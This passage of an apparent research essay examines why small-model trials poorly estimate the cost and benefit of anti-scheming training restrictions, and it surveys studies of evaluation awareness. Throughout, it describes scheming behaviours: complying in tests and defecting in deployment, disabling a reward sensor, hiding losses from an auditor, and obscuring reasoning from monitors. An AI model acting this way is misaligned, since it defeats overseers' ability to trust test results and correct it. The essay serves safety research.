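# Estimating the cost and benefit of training restrictions on capabilities that small models lack

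## Training restrictions, the capacities they target and how their cost is usually estimated

A training restriction is a limit on the data, objectives or environments used to train an AI model, meant to keep the model from acquiring or strengthening some capacity. Researchers have proposed several restrictions to protect against scheming, in which a model behaves well during training or testing as a strategy for gaining power or protecting its goals later. A developer considering one needs to know how much it would reduce useful performance and how much it would improve safety. Developers usually estimate both effects using small models, because they are cheap to train.

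Suppose a laboratory's safety team asks its engineers to leave all text about AI testing out of the training data for their next large model. The engineers train two small models, one on the full collection of text and one on a copy without that material. Both get the same scores on every benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The engineers learn very little from this about whether the removal would hurt the large model. A small model may be unable to use what it reads about AI testing, in which case losing the text could not have hurt it, but the large model might well be able to use that text, in helpful or harmful ways.

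The case is invented but resembles real work. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The filtered model's average score across seven benchmarks was 0.48, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model.

### How developers train a model and try out changes

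Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, which usually takes most of the computing power, the model processes a vast body of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. The pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average, over all positions in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69.

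Midtraining, the next stage, has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. That paper uses the term for any phase that falls between pretraining and the final stages in both order and length, and in which developers mix general text with more specialized material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. Tice and colleagues, for example, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then midtrained on 50 billion, extending the length of text their model could handle at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384.

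The final stages of training, called post-training, turn this text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. They often include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The tasks come from environments such as a coding sandbox, a game, or a simulated customer with a complaint.

Developers typically start with a small-scale comparison to estimate the effect of changing any of these stages. They train two small models that differ only in the proposed change and compare their loss and benchmark scores. A more careful version repeats the comparison at several model sizes and extrapolates the trend to larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) did this with models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical text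 as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Researchers work with small models mainly because large ones are expensive to train. Tice and colleagues trained models far behind the frontier, yet each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, and they could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether a gap like 0.48 against 0.49 is a loss caused by the restriction or just chance variation.

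The method can work well when small models already have the capacity at stake. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared models pretrained with and without harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the chance level, and the models kept their beneficial capabilities. The unfiltered models had some of this harmful knowledge. It is much less certain that small models have the capacities targeted by the proposals aimed at scheming.

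### Scheming and the capacities behind it

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines whether ordinary training methods would produce schemers. Carlsmith roughly estimates the chance at 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model trained on diverse, long, real-world tasks.

The report breaks scheming into three components:

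- Situational awareness. The model understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process rewards, and the basic nature of the world around it.
- Goals reaching beyond the training episode. An episode, in Carlsmith's sense, is the span of time over which training actively presses the model to optimize. A schemer cares about what happens after that.
- Seeking reward as a means to power. The model aims for reward during the episode because it expects this to leave it, or other AIs, with more power later.

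Carlsmith treats all three as requirements for scheming, so removing any one should in principle prevent it. The proposals therefore target different requirements. A developer that cannot accept the losses from one restriction might still manage another.

**Long-horizon planning** bears on the second component. If training episodes last a month, an action today can be rewarded or penalized for its effects a month from now. Carlsmith notes that this still puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year after next. But it may build habits that a schemer could use, such as reasoning about distant consequences and predicting them accurately. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, though he calls part of this intuition very hazy.

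The matching restriction shortens the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards influence how training reinforces an action. In ordinary RL, training favors the action at step *i* that leads to the largest expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … up to the last step,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward remains. Say an agent can take a quick fix worth 1 now, or lay groundwork worth nothing now and 5 two steps later. With γ at 0.9 the groundwork is worth 0.81 × 5, or 4.05, and training favors it. With a one-step horizon the quick fix wins. The arithmetic is the same when the "groundwork" consists of disabling a sensor on which the reward depends, and that is the kind of plan the restriction should discourage.

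A model trained with a short optimization horizon can still be useful for long tasks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method that pairs one-step optimization with an overseer's forecast of each action's later usefulness, notes that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. But short horizons do not guarantee short-term goals. Carlsmith warns that if overseers reward today's behavior according to the long-term results they expect from it, the model may come to care about those results for their own sake. An overseer's forecast is also likely to be noisier than an observed outcome, which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal training has instilled.

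**Situational awareness** is itself a component of scheming. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the clearest reason to worry about it. A strategic AI that can distinguish tests from deployment (real use), and cares only about outcomes in deployment, can comply in every test and defect afterwards, so good test results are no evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Large models have shown some ability to recognise tests for a while. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during a test for political sycophancy that it thought it was being tested, though the evaluators themselves called the test "somewhat clumsy."

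The obvious restriction is to remove documents about AI training and testing. Beren (2023), in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, lists what a deceptive model would have to know: that it is an AI whose goals differ from its makers', what behavior overseers expect, how to recognize real deployment, and roughly how any tools for inspecting its internals work. Beren argues that a model could not work all this out from scratch. He proposes removing the main online forums for AI safety and machine-learning research papers, which he guesses would eliminate about 80% of the worrying material. Developers who want help with safety research could later fine-tune a model on the removed material, once it has passed safety checks.

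How much filtering documents would achieve depends on what kind of knowledge matters. Carlsmith separates general information, such as how machine learning works, from "self-locating" information, such as which model this is and which laboratory is training it. Filtering mainly limits general information. A model can pick up self-locating information from fine-tuning, live internet access or a user's email, and a more sophisticated model can infer more of what its developers tried to hide. Carlsmith still considers avoiding situational awareness an important path to explore, because some valuable work, such as coding, may not need much of it.

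**Strategic reasoning** means choosing actions by predicting how other agents, including overseers, will respond. It matters for the third component because a model has to work out that pleasing its overseers now will benefit it later, and then predict what will please them. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, warns that capable models can infer the purpose of a training environment and optimize for the oversight signal, and that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to obscure that reasoning.

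This restriction excludes training environments that reward outwitting an overseer. A developer might drop a simulated business in which an agent earns more by hiding losses from an auditor, or a task that rewards getting forbidden code past a reviewer. It is hard to decide which environments to exclude, because any environment with a fallible grader rewards fooling the grader to some degree, whether or not its designers intended it. A strict version of this rule could therefore exclude a great deal of ordinary training.

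### What a restriction can cost

The cost of a safety measure is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned alternative, including developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a total loss of performance, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

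The tax from a training restriction has two parts. The targeted cost is the useful performance lost because the target capacity is weaker, and the side cost is the performance lost for any other reason.

Removing text about AI can have both kinds of cost. A personal assistant needs to know the time, whose calendar it is editing and what it can and cannot do. If the removal weakens this kind of awareness, the assistant gets worse at its job, which is a targeted cost. The filter also shrinks the supply of text. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data, and they filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a run of 500 billion. Any harm from the repetition is a side cost, and so is the loss of useful, unrelated documents that contained a blocked word.

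The costs of the other restrictions also divide into targeted losses and side costs. Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with a shortened horizon to miss some excellent strategies because no overseer could have seen their value in advance, which is a targeted loss. If the overseers' ratings are also erratic, the model learns less from each attempt even on tasks that need no planning, which is a side cost. Leaving out adversarial environments could weaken a model at negotiation or at defending computer networks, which depend on predicting an opponent. It could also simply leave the model with less practice.

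Side costs can appear at any model size, so a small-scale comparison has a fair chance of catching them. A targeted cost can appear only in a model that would otherwise have had the capacity. The laboratory in the opening example therefore learned that its filter probably did no serious incidental damage, at least to small models. Arguments about cost can also overlook the targeted cost. Beren expects removing the safety forums to have a low cost, partly because they make up a tiny share of the training text. That is a good reason to expect a small side cost, but it has little bearing on the targeted cost, since a small body of text could supply most of what a model knows about its own testing.

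### Three units of price

Developers can state each cost in benchmark points, extra computing power or delay. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes between a safer system's ability to compete on performance, on cost and on date.

Benchmark points are the easiest to collect and the hardest to interpret, because nobody can say offhand what two points are worth. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, suggests a remedy in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: measure how much more computing power the safer model needs, when in use, to get back to the original performance. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If a tenth of all tasks need the best of four answers, Leike puts the tax at 40%. (That is right if the four come on top of a first attempt. If they replace it, the extra is 30%.)

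One can do the same with training compute. Rathi and Radford plotted the loss of their unfiltered models against training compute to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one. On medical text, their largest model trained with individual tokens removed did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtering was meant to worsen performance on that text. To estimate its cost, one can repeat the calculation on text that a developer wants the model to handle well.

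Delay matters because competitors keep making progress. Leike recalls that the alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months and a later model would need about three because the team could reuse what it had built.

A loss in benchmark score can be converted into extra compute, time or money. Suppose a restricted model scores 70 on a coding benchmark and its unrestricted twin scores 72. The laboratory knows from earlier models that each doubling of training compute adds 4 points, with or without the restriction. Recovering the 2 lost points therefore takes half a doubling, which is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times the original compute. If the original run lasted 100 days, the same chips would need about 41 more days. If the laboratory rents more chips to avoid the delay, a $100 million run costs about $41 million more.

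Whether that is too much depends on the use. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to its models, since customers can switch easily. A far larger tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If such research would normally cost 1% of the budget for a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

All these conversions need a benchmark on which scores rise with compute. If every model that the laboratory can afford to train scores at chance, doubling the compute adds no points, so a difference in points can't be converted into compute. Rathi and Radford had this problem even with medical knowledge. Their smaller models, even those trained without filtering, did too poorly on the question benchmarks to show whether filtering had any effect, so they used those benchmarks only for the models with 1.8 billion parameters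 and judged the rest by their loss.

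## Why no measured difference in a small model is not evidence of no cost

Scores at chance cause a worse problem than an awkward unit conversion, because they can hide the cost of a restriction altogether. The argument against relying on small-scale comparisons runs as follows:

1. The restriction lowers useful performance only by weakening the target capacity.
2. The small model lacks that capacity, with or without the restriction.
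3. On tasks that need the capacity, both versions therefore get the lowest score the test can register (a floor effect).
4. The comparison therefore cannot tell a free restriction from an expensive one.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim that a restriction has a cost only through the target capacity is false as stated, because it leaves out side costs. Experiments with ordinary changes to training data suggest that side costs can often be detected in small models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models of 57 million and 760 million parameters across many training datasets. Except on two question-answering tasks, a dataset that raised or lowered the small model's loss generally did the same to the large model's, although the small models used 175 times less compute. *DataDecide* (2025) tested 25 collections of training text and found that the ranking of 150-million-parameter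 models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. The argument therefore has to be limited to the targeted cost, for which the claim is true by definition.

Whether small models lack the target capacities has to be tested, and the answer may differ between capacities. Researchers who study training data tend to use very small models. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) lists a series of well-known filtering studies that used models with at most about two billion parameters, and acknowledges that complex reasoning may appear only in larger models or later in training.

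The floor effect is well documented for difficult tasks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* that small models can all have indistinguishable accuracy on hard reasoning problems, so accuracy can't be used to rank them. But the floor matters only if the test includes tasks that need the capacity. A model gains nothing on a school science quiz from knowing whether someone is testing it, so even a large model would show no difference there. The restricted and unrestricted versions could both score 70%, far above chance, and we would still learn nothing about the cost we wanted to measure.

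Suppose a developer thinks a restriction is equally likely to have no cost or a large cost. If the small model certainly lacks the capacity, the scores will match either way and the odds stay even. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the small model has enough of the capacity for the test to reveal a large cost. Matching scores then have a probability of 1 if the restriction has no cost and 0.9 if it has a large cost, so the developer's probability of a large cost should fall from 50% to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. The trial provides some evidence, but so little that it should hardly affect the decision.

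### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a flat result can conceal. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it in a method for forecasting when an ability will appear:

Performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as developers train larger models on more text. It is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. B is the floor, the score from guessing. E is the emergence point, the loss at which performance first rises above the floor. A is the number of points gained for each nat the loss falls below E.

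On a test with four answer options, B is 25%. Suppose the slope A is 50 points per nat and the emergence point E is 1.8. A restriction might do nothing, it might delay the capacity by moving E to 1.7, or it might leave E unchanged and halve A to 25 points per nat.

| Pretraining loss | No effect | Emergence point moved to 1.7 | Slope halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1.9 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
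| 1.7 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| 1.6 | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 35% | 32.5% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 50% | 40% |

A laboratory whose small models have a loss of 2.0 measures a score of 25% whether the restriction lowers the score at a loss of 1.5 by 0, 5 or 7.5 points. Its small-model data therefore fit all three possibilities equally well.

Training more small models does not help if they all fall on the flat part of the curve. Results at 2.0 and 1.9 show that the emergence point is below 1.9, but not how far below, and they do not show the slope. Extrapolating the trend, the usual remedy for small-scale results, just extends a flat line. When every existing model performs at chance on a task, Snell and colleagues know of no way to predict when or whether performance will rise above chance, apart from the approach they propose, which involves fine-tuning the small models.

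Even a first result above the floor can be a poor guide to a restriction's effect at lower loss. At a loss of 1.6, delaying the capacity and halving its slope both lower the score by 5 points. At 1.2, the delay still lowers it by 5 points, but the halved slope lowers it by 15. This difference also affects the alignment tax. An unrestricted model reaches 40% at a loss of 1.5. To match that, the delayed model has to reach a loss of 1.4 and the half-slope model has to reach 1.2. Reaching 1.2 takes much more compute, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

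Real curves do not have such sharp corners. Snell and colleagues chose this shape to mark clearly where improvement begins, not to forecast performance accurately after that point. But any curve that is flat over the range of the small models will produce the same masking.

### Data that only the larger models learn

Gu, Lyu and colleagues observed something very similar in real training runs (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as a person's birthplace or employer. They trained models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all with the same share of biographies. Models below a critical size remembered almost none of the facts, but above that size accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%.

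Longer training barely helped the models below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters saw each biography about 3,000 times and still scored near zero. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. They argue that such a model reduces its average loss most by storing whatever best helps it predict its training text, which for a small model is common patterns in web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful of those patterns, so learning the biographies reduces its loss more than learning the patterns that remain.

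Suppose a developer tested the effect of removing the biographies. Below the critical size, the model would lose no recall and might even improve slightly on everything else, since web text would take up the freed space. Above the critical size, the model would lose most of what it knew about these people. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give "little to no predictive signal" about how larger ones perform on a small data domain. Text about AI training and testing is also a small domain, so the result is relevant to filtering it out. Still, memorizing random facts is much simpler than situational awareness. The sharp thresholds also appeared when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, but that too is very different from reasoning about overseers.

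### The hidden benefit and the visible side cost

A trial on a small model also fails to show the benefit of a restriction, for the same reason. If scheming requires situational awareness and the small model has none, neither the restricted nor the unrestricted version will scheme, and both will score zero on a test for scheming. Zero is the desired score, so the developer could easily mistake this result for success, but it doesn't show whether the restriction would prevent scheming in a model capable of it.

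The cost and benefit of a restriction may become measurable at different points. Carlsmith gives three requirements for scheming, so it may appear only after a model has acquired the capacity that the restriction targets. Suppose the capacity emerges at a loss of 1.8 and scheming at 1.6. A developer testing models at 1.7 would see the restriction's cost but no sign of the scheming it would prevent. The developer might then drop the restriction just before it became useful.

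Side costs, by contrast, are visible even in small models. Suppose that removing some text forces a laboratory to repeat other documents, which raises the loss by 0.02 nats at every model size. The small trial detects this increase, and the laboratory uses the numbers above to calculate that it will lower the large model's score from 40% to 39%. If the restriction also moves the emergence point to 1.7, the large model will actually score 34%. The trial has correctly measured one point of the six-point drop, but its precision may make the laboratory too confident in its estimate of the total.

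A test on a small model can also overstate a restriction's cost. If an overseer gives erratic ratings, a shortened planning horizon could appear to have a very high cost. A laboratory might then abandon the restriction because of a side cost that better ratings would have removed, without learning that the targeted cost was small.

### Models with equal scores can respond differently to training

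So far the trouble has come from scores at the floor, or from tests that don't call on the capacity. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, prove a result that applies at any score. They consider two checkpoints (saved copies of models partway through training) with identical scores on a set of tests. Each then goes through the same further training, and its response is the resulting change in scores per unit of training. Call the responses r and r′. Anyone who predicts the response from the current scores alone must make the same prediction for both checkpoints, and the theorem states that

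the larger of the two errors ≥ ½ · ‖r − r′‖,

where ‖r − r′‖ is the distance between the responses. If one checkpoint would gain 10 points and the other 2, the best single prediction is 6, which is wrong by 4 for each. The proof takes one line: the distance between the responses cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the prediction, so at least one of those distances is half the gap or more. A perfect prediction from scores is possible only if all checkpoints with the same scores respond identically.

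Equal scores above the floor therefore don't guarantee that a restriction has no cost either. A filter applied in pretraining could leave a small model's scores unchanged and still affect how much the model learns from later reinforcement learning on long tasks. The theorem concerns further training of existing checkpoints. Laboratories usually train their large models from scratch, but the same reasoning applies to model size. In the worked example, the small model scores 25% whether the restriction has no effect or halves the slope, while the large model scores 40% in the first case and 32.5% in the second. Any forecast of the large model's score based on the small model's score alone must be wrong by at least 3.75 percentage points in one of the two cases.

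The mathematics is simple, but it doesn't show whether models with equal scores often respond differently. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that current scores are a poor guide to how a model will respond. They used five families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint four very short bouts of fine-tuning on artificial tasks, using 32 examples each time, and recorded how its scores changed. On GLM-4-9B, a family they had held back, predictions based on these changes had a mean squared error 71.8% lower than predictions based on current scores. This figure may overstate how informative the short bouts are, because in the three families used for development, predicting the average response of the other families worked almost as well.

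### Is the floor an artefact of coarse scoring?

The most serious objection is that the floor may not be real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

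Their explanation is easy to reproduce. Suppose a test gives credit for a five-digit arithmetic answer only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability 0.5, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. That rises to 17% at a probability of 0.7 and 59% at 0.9, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with a probability of 0.25 per digit solves about one problem in a thousand, so it will score zero on a test of 100 problems about nine times out of ten.

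The evidence for this explanation was strong. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labeled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested performed above chance. They concluded that some reported cases of emergence were mirages, but did not claim that emergence never happens.

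Later work found jumps that finer scoring did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematical word problems in English or Chinese, models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to the right answer, which is continuous and so should reveal any gradual progress. This probability also stayed flat, then rose at about the same loss. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU, which is one of these exams, and on a test of common sense.

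Some small models may know more than their scores suggest, which could explain these results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point to earlier findings that MMLU scores jump when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions. They also offer a third account of emergence, in which chance plays a large part. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the task and one that could not, and the split remained under continuous scoring. The probability of landing in the successful group rose gradually with size, and some models succeeded at sizes where most still failed.

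If the target capacities behave like this, one small model scoring at the floor does not prove that all models of its size lack the capacity. A developer could train many models with and without the restriction and compare how often each version succeeds, but this would be expensive, because detecting a fall in the success rate from 10% to 5% with reasonable reliability takes more than 400 training runs of each version.

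The dispute has since narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases of emergence, because researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous scores and internal representations. But we cannot tell from evidence on exams and arithmetic whether long-horizon planning, situational awareness or strategic reasoning emerges suddenly.

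### What would follow if these capacities grow smoothly

If the objection is right about the target capacities, then small models have a little of each, and the claim that they lack them is false. A sensitive enough measure could then detect a targeted cost early, and finding no difference on that measure would be evidence that the restriction had little cost. The same would be true of the benefit if small models had faint tendencies toward scheming that a restriction could reduce.

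The original warning would still apply to any trial that used coarse tests, because the comparison fails whenever the recorded scores are at the floor, whatever the model's underlying ability. In the example of five-digit answers, suppose a restriction lowers the probability of getting each digit right by one percentage point. For a small model that falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the share of fully correct answers drops by 0.3 points, which most tests could not distinguish from noise. For a large model that falls from 0.90 to 0.89, it drops by 3.2 points. If the capability grows smoothly, the developer can fix the problem with better measurement, whereas a true threshold would require testing a model that has crossed it.

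Better measurement does help with some ordinary skills. *DataDecide* scored small models by the probabilities they assign to answers instead of by accuracy. On several benchmarks, including two coding tests, these scores correctly predicted, more than 80% of the time, which training data would be better for a billion-parameter model, using 0.01% of the compute.

However, a continuous score does not guarantee a good forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice tests, including a set of difficult science questions. On about 90% of those questions, the raw probability of the right answer rose closely in step with training compute. When they measured that probability relative to the other options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, the same was true of only about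 40%. The probability of the wrong answers also changes as models grow, and less predictably. A developer forecasting whether a model will choose to deceive an overseer would face the same difficulty, because the outcome depends on how attractive the alternatives are as well as on how well the model understands deception.

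## Whether small models lack these capacities or only score zero on them

A small model that scores no better than guessing may lack the capacity, or it may have a little of it but succeed too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. It may also have the capacity but not show it, because the prompt doesn't bring it out or the model can't answer in the required format. The score is the same in each case, so a developer needs further tests to find out whether a comparison at that size can reveal anything about a restriction's cost.

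| State of the capacity | What would reveal it | What comparing small models can show about the targeted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Every more sensitive test also comes out at chance | Nothing |
| Too weak to register | Many more attempts, or a continuous score | The cost at that size, if the measure is fine enough |
| Present but not expressed | A look at the model's internal workings, a different prompt or brief fine-tuning | Nothing from ordinary scores, but possibly something once the model expresses the capacity |

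A developer cannot show directly that a small model lacks a capacity and can only rule out the alternatives, so a claim of absence is only as strong as the tests that failed to find the capacity. A developer who mistakes a weak capacity for an absent one discards evidence that takes little compute to collect. If the capacity is present but unexpressed and the developer thinks it is absent, they may expect the restriction's drawbacks, or the capacity's dangers, to appear only in a much larger model, even though a round of post-training could bring the capacity out at the present size.

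### Evaluation awareness: three studies that seem to disagree

Evaluation awareness, a part of situational awareness, is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Three studies have measured it in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and reached different conclusions about how it changes with model size.

All three use a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a model rates how test-like each prompt is, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen prompt from real use. For example, if two test prompts are rated 0.9 and 0.4, and two real ones are rated 0.6 and 0.2, the test prompt is rated higher in three of the four possible test-real pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A score far below 0.5 means that the ratings do separate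 the two kinds of prompt, but real prompts tend to be rated as more test-like than test prompts.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used linear probes to study 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe classifies prompts using a weighted sum of activations, the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. Chaudhary and colleagues built their probes from the difference between the average activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts, using 203 prompt pairs. They then tried the probes on 400 prompts from a public benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, and kept the best layer for each model. The larger the model, the further its AUROC was from 0.5, which is chance level. They describe the trend as a power law (a curve on which each tenfold increase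 in size multiplies the result by the same factor) and propose using it to forecast awareness in future models.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) built and tested probes with the same two sets of prompts, but on 11 other models with more sizes in each family. The power law did not hold. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion, then partly recovered. Manek also asked each model directly whether the prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment, and the answers often had little relation to the probe's results.

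| Model | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The smallest Llama model had the strongest internal signal of all 11 models, but its answers were no more accurate than chance. This suggests that the model has the capacity but does not express it, although part of the trouble was following instructions. Only 60% of its answers were in a usable form, and the accuracy figure covers only those.

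*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three studies, covering 37 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In its main test of detection, the models themselves classified 500 chat transcripts. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer scored near chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. Scores rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. On that trend, it raised scores about as much as making a model 5 to 270 times larger. However, the biggest gains came in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so a very small model may benefit much less.

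### How far the three studies measure the same thing

Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek measure nearly the same thing but disagree about whether one curve relating awareness to model size fits every family. The case for a single curve is weak. Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, whose awareness did not rise with size, because they thought Qwen models had probably seen some benchmarks in training. Manek checked for this on the benchmark in question and found no sign that Qwen had memorized it. Manek also points out that the earlier study included only one or two sizes of most families, too few to show a dip in the middle.

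The decline in Gemma 2 may not be reliable either. Nayan and colleagues ran their own probes on part of the same benchmark, and their scores rose from 0.675 to 0.755 between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models without instruction tuning. Manek's scores fell by about as much between the same two sizes. Some of this is noise. With 400 prompts, half of each kind, AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 when there is no signal, and picking the best of several dozen layers pushes the result further from 0.5. A score of 0.586 could therefore mean very little. A drop of 0.17 is too large to be noise, but differences in procedure evidently matter about as much as differences in model size.

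The transcript test measures whether a model can use information about its setting to give an answer, while a probe measures whether that information is available inside the model. Across the models that Nayan and colleagues tested, the two scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.11). So larger models can get better at reporting that they are being tested even if the internal signal doesn't grow.

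Even two tests that both rely on the model's own answers can disagree. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answered 77% of Manek's questions correctly, but models of that size scored near chance on the transcripts. The 27-billion-parameter model scored at chance on Manek's questions, but its instruction-tuned version was among the best on the transcripts, at 0.693. Depending on which test a developer used, they could conclude that only the small model has the capacity or that only the large one does.

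### Recognizing a test or recognizing its format

The successful models may also be recognizing the format of benchmark questions, which tend to have lettered options and tidy wording, rather than recognizing that they are being tested. To separate the two, Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that varies format and purpose independently, so that some real requests look like benchmark items and some tests look like casual chat. Several good detectors scored much lower on this set. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion fell from 0.644 to 0.491. They scored above 0.9 on test prompts in benchmark format but near zero on real requests in the same format, because they classified anything that looked like a benchmark as a test. The best score on this set was 0.622, from a model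 with 1 billion parameters.

Even very small models carry some internal information about whether a prompt is a test, beyond its layout. On the same controlled prompts, probes of ten Gemma models scored between 0.631 and 0.752, and one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.745.

However, a probe may pick out a difference in the activations that the model itself never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model is aware of the difference. To test whether a model uses the signal, Nayan and colleagues pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along the probe's direction at three layers at once. The model became worse at classifying transcripts, and its rate of complying with harmful requests shifted by 7.5 percentage points, while pushes in random directions had no such effect. This is good evidence that a model of that size uses the signal. An exploratory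 analysis of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly found features that respond to formatting.

The claim that small models lack evaluation awareness is therefore too strong. Models of about a billion parameters appear to hold relevant information that they seldom turn into correct answers. Models of 7 to 14 billion have a moderate ability that depends heavily on format. A laboratory might learn something by testing a restriction on such models with probes and format-controlled prompts, but it would learn almost nothing from a flat result on transcript classification at 1 billion parameters. Evaluation awareness is only one part of situational awareness. A model could spot benchmark questions reliably without knowing how it was trained or what its training rewards, and none of these three studies tests small models for that knowledge.

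### Long-horizon planning: seconds against hours

The gap between small and large models is far wider on long tasks. Performance on these tasks is usually measured by the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an AI agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. To estimate it, METR gives the agent more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

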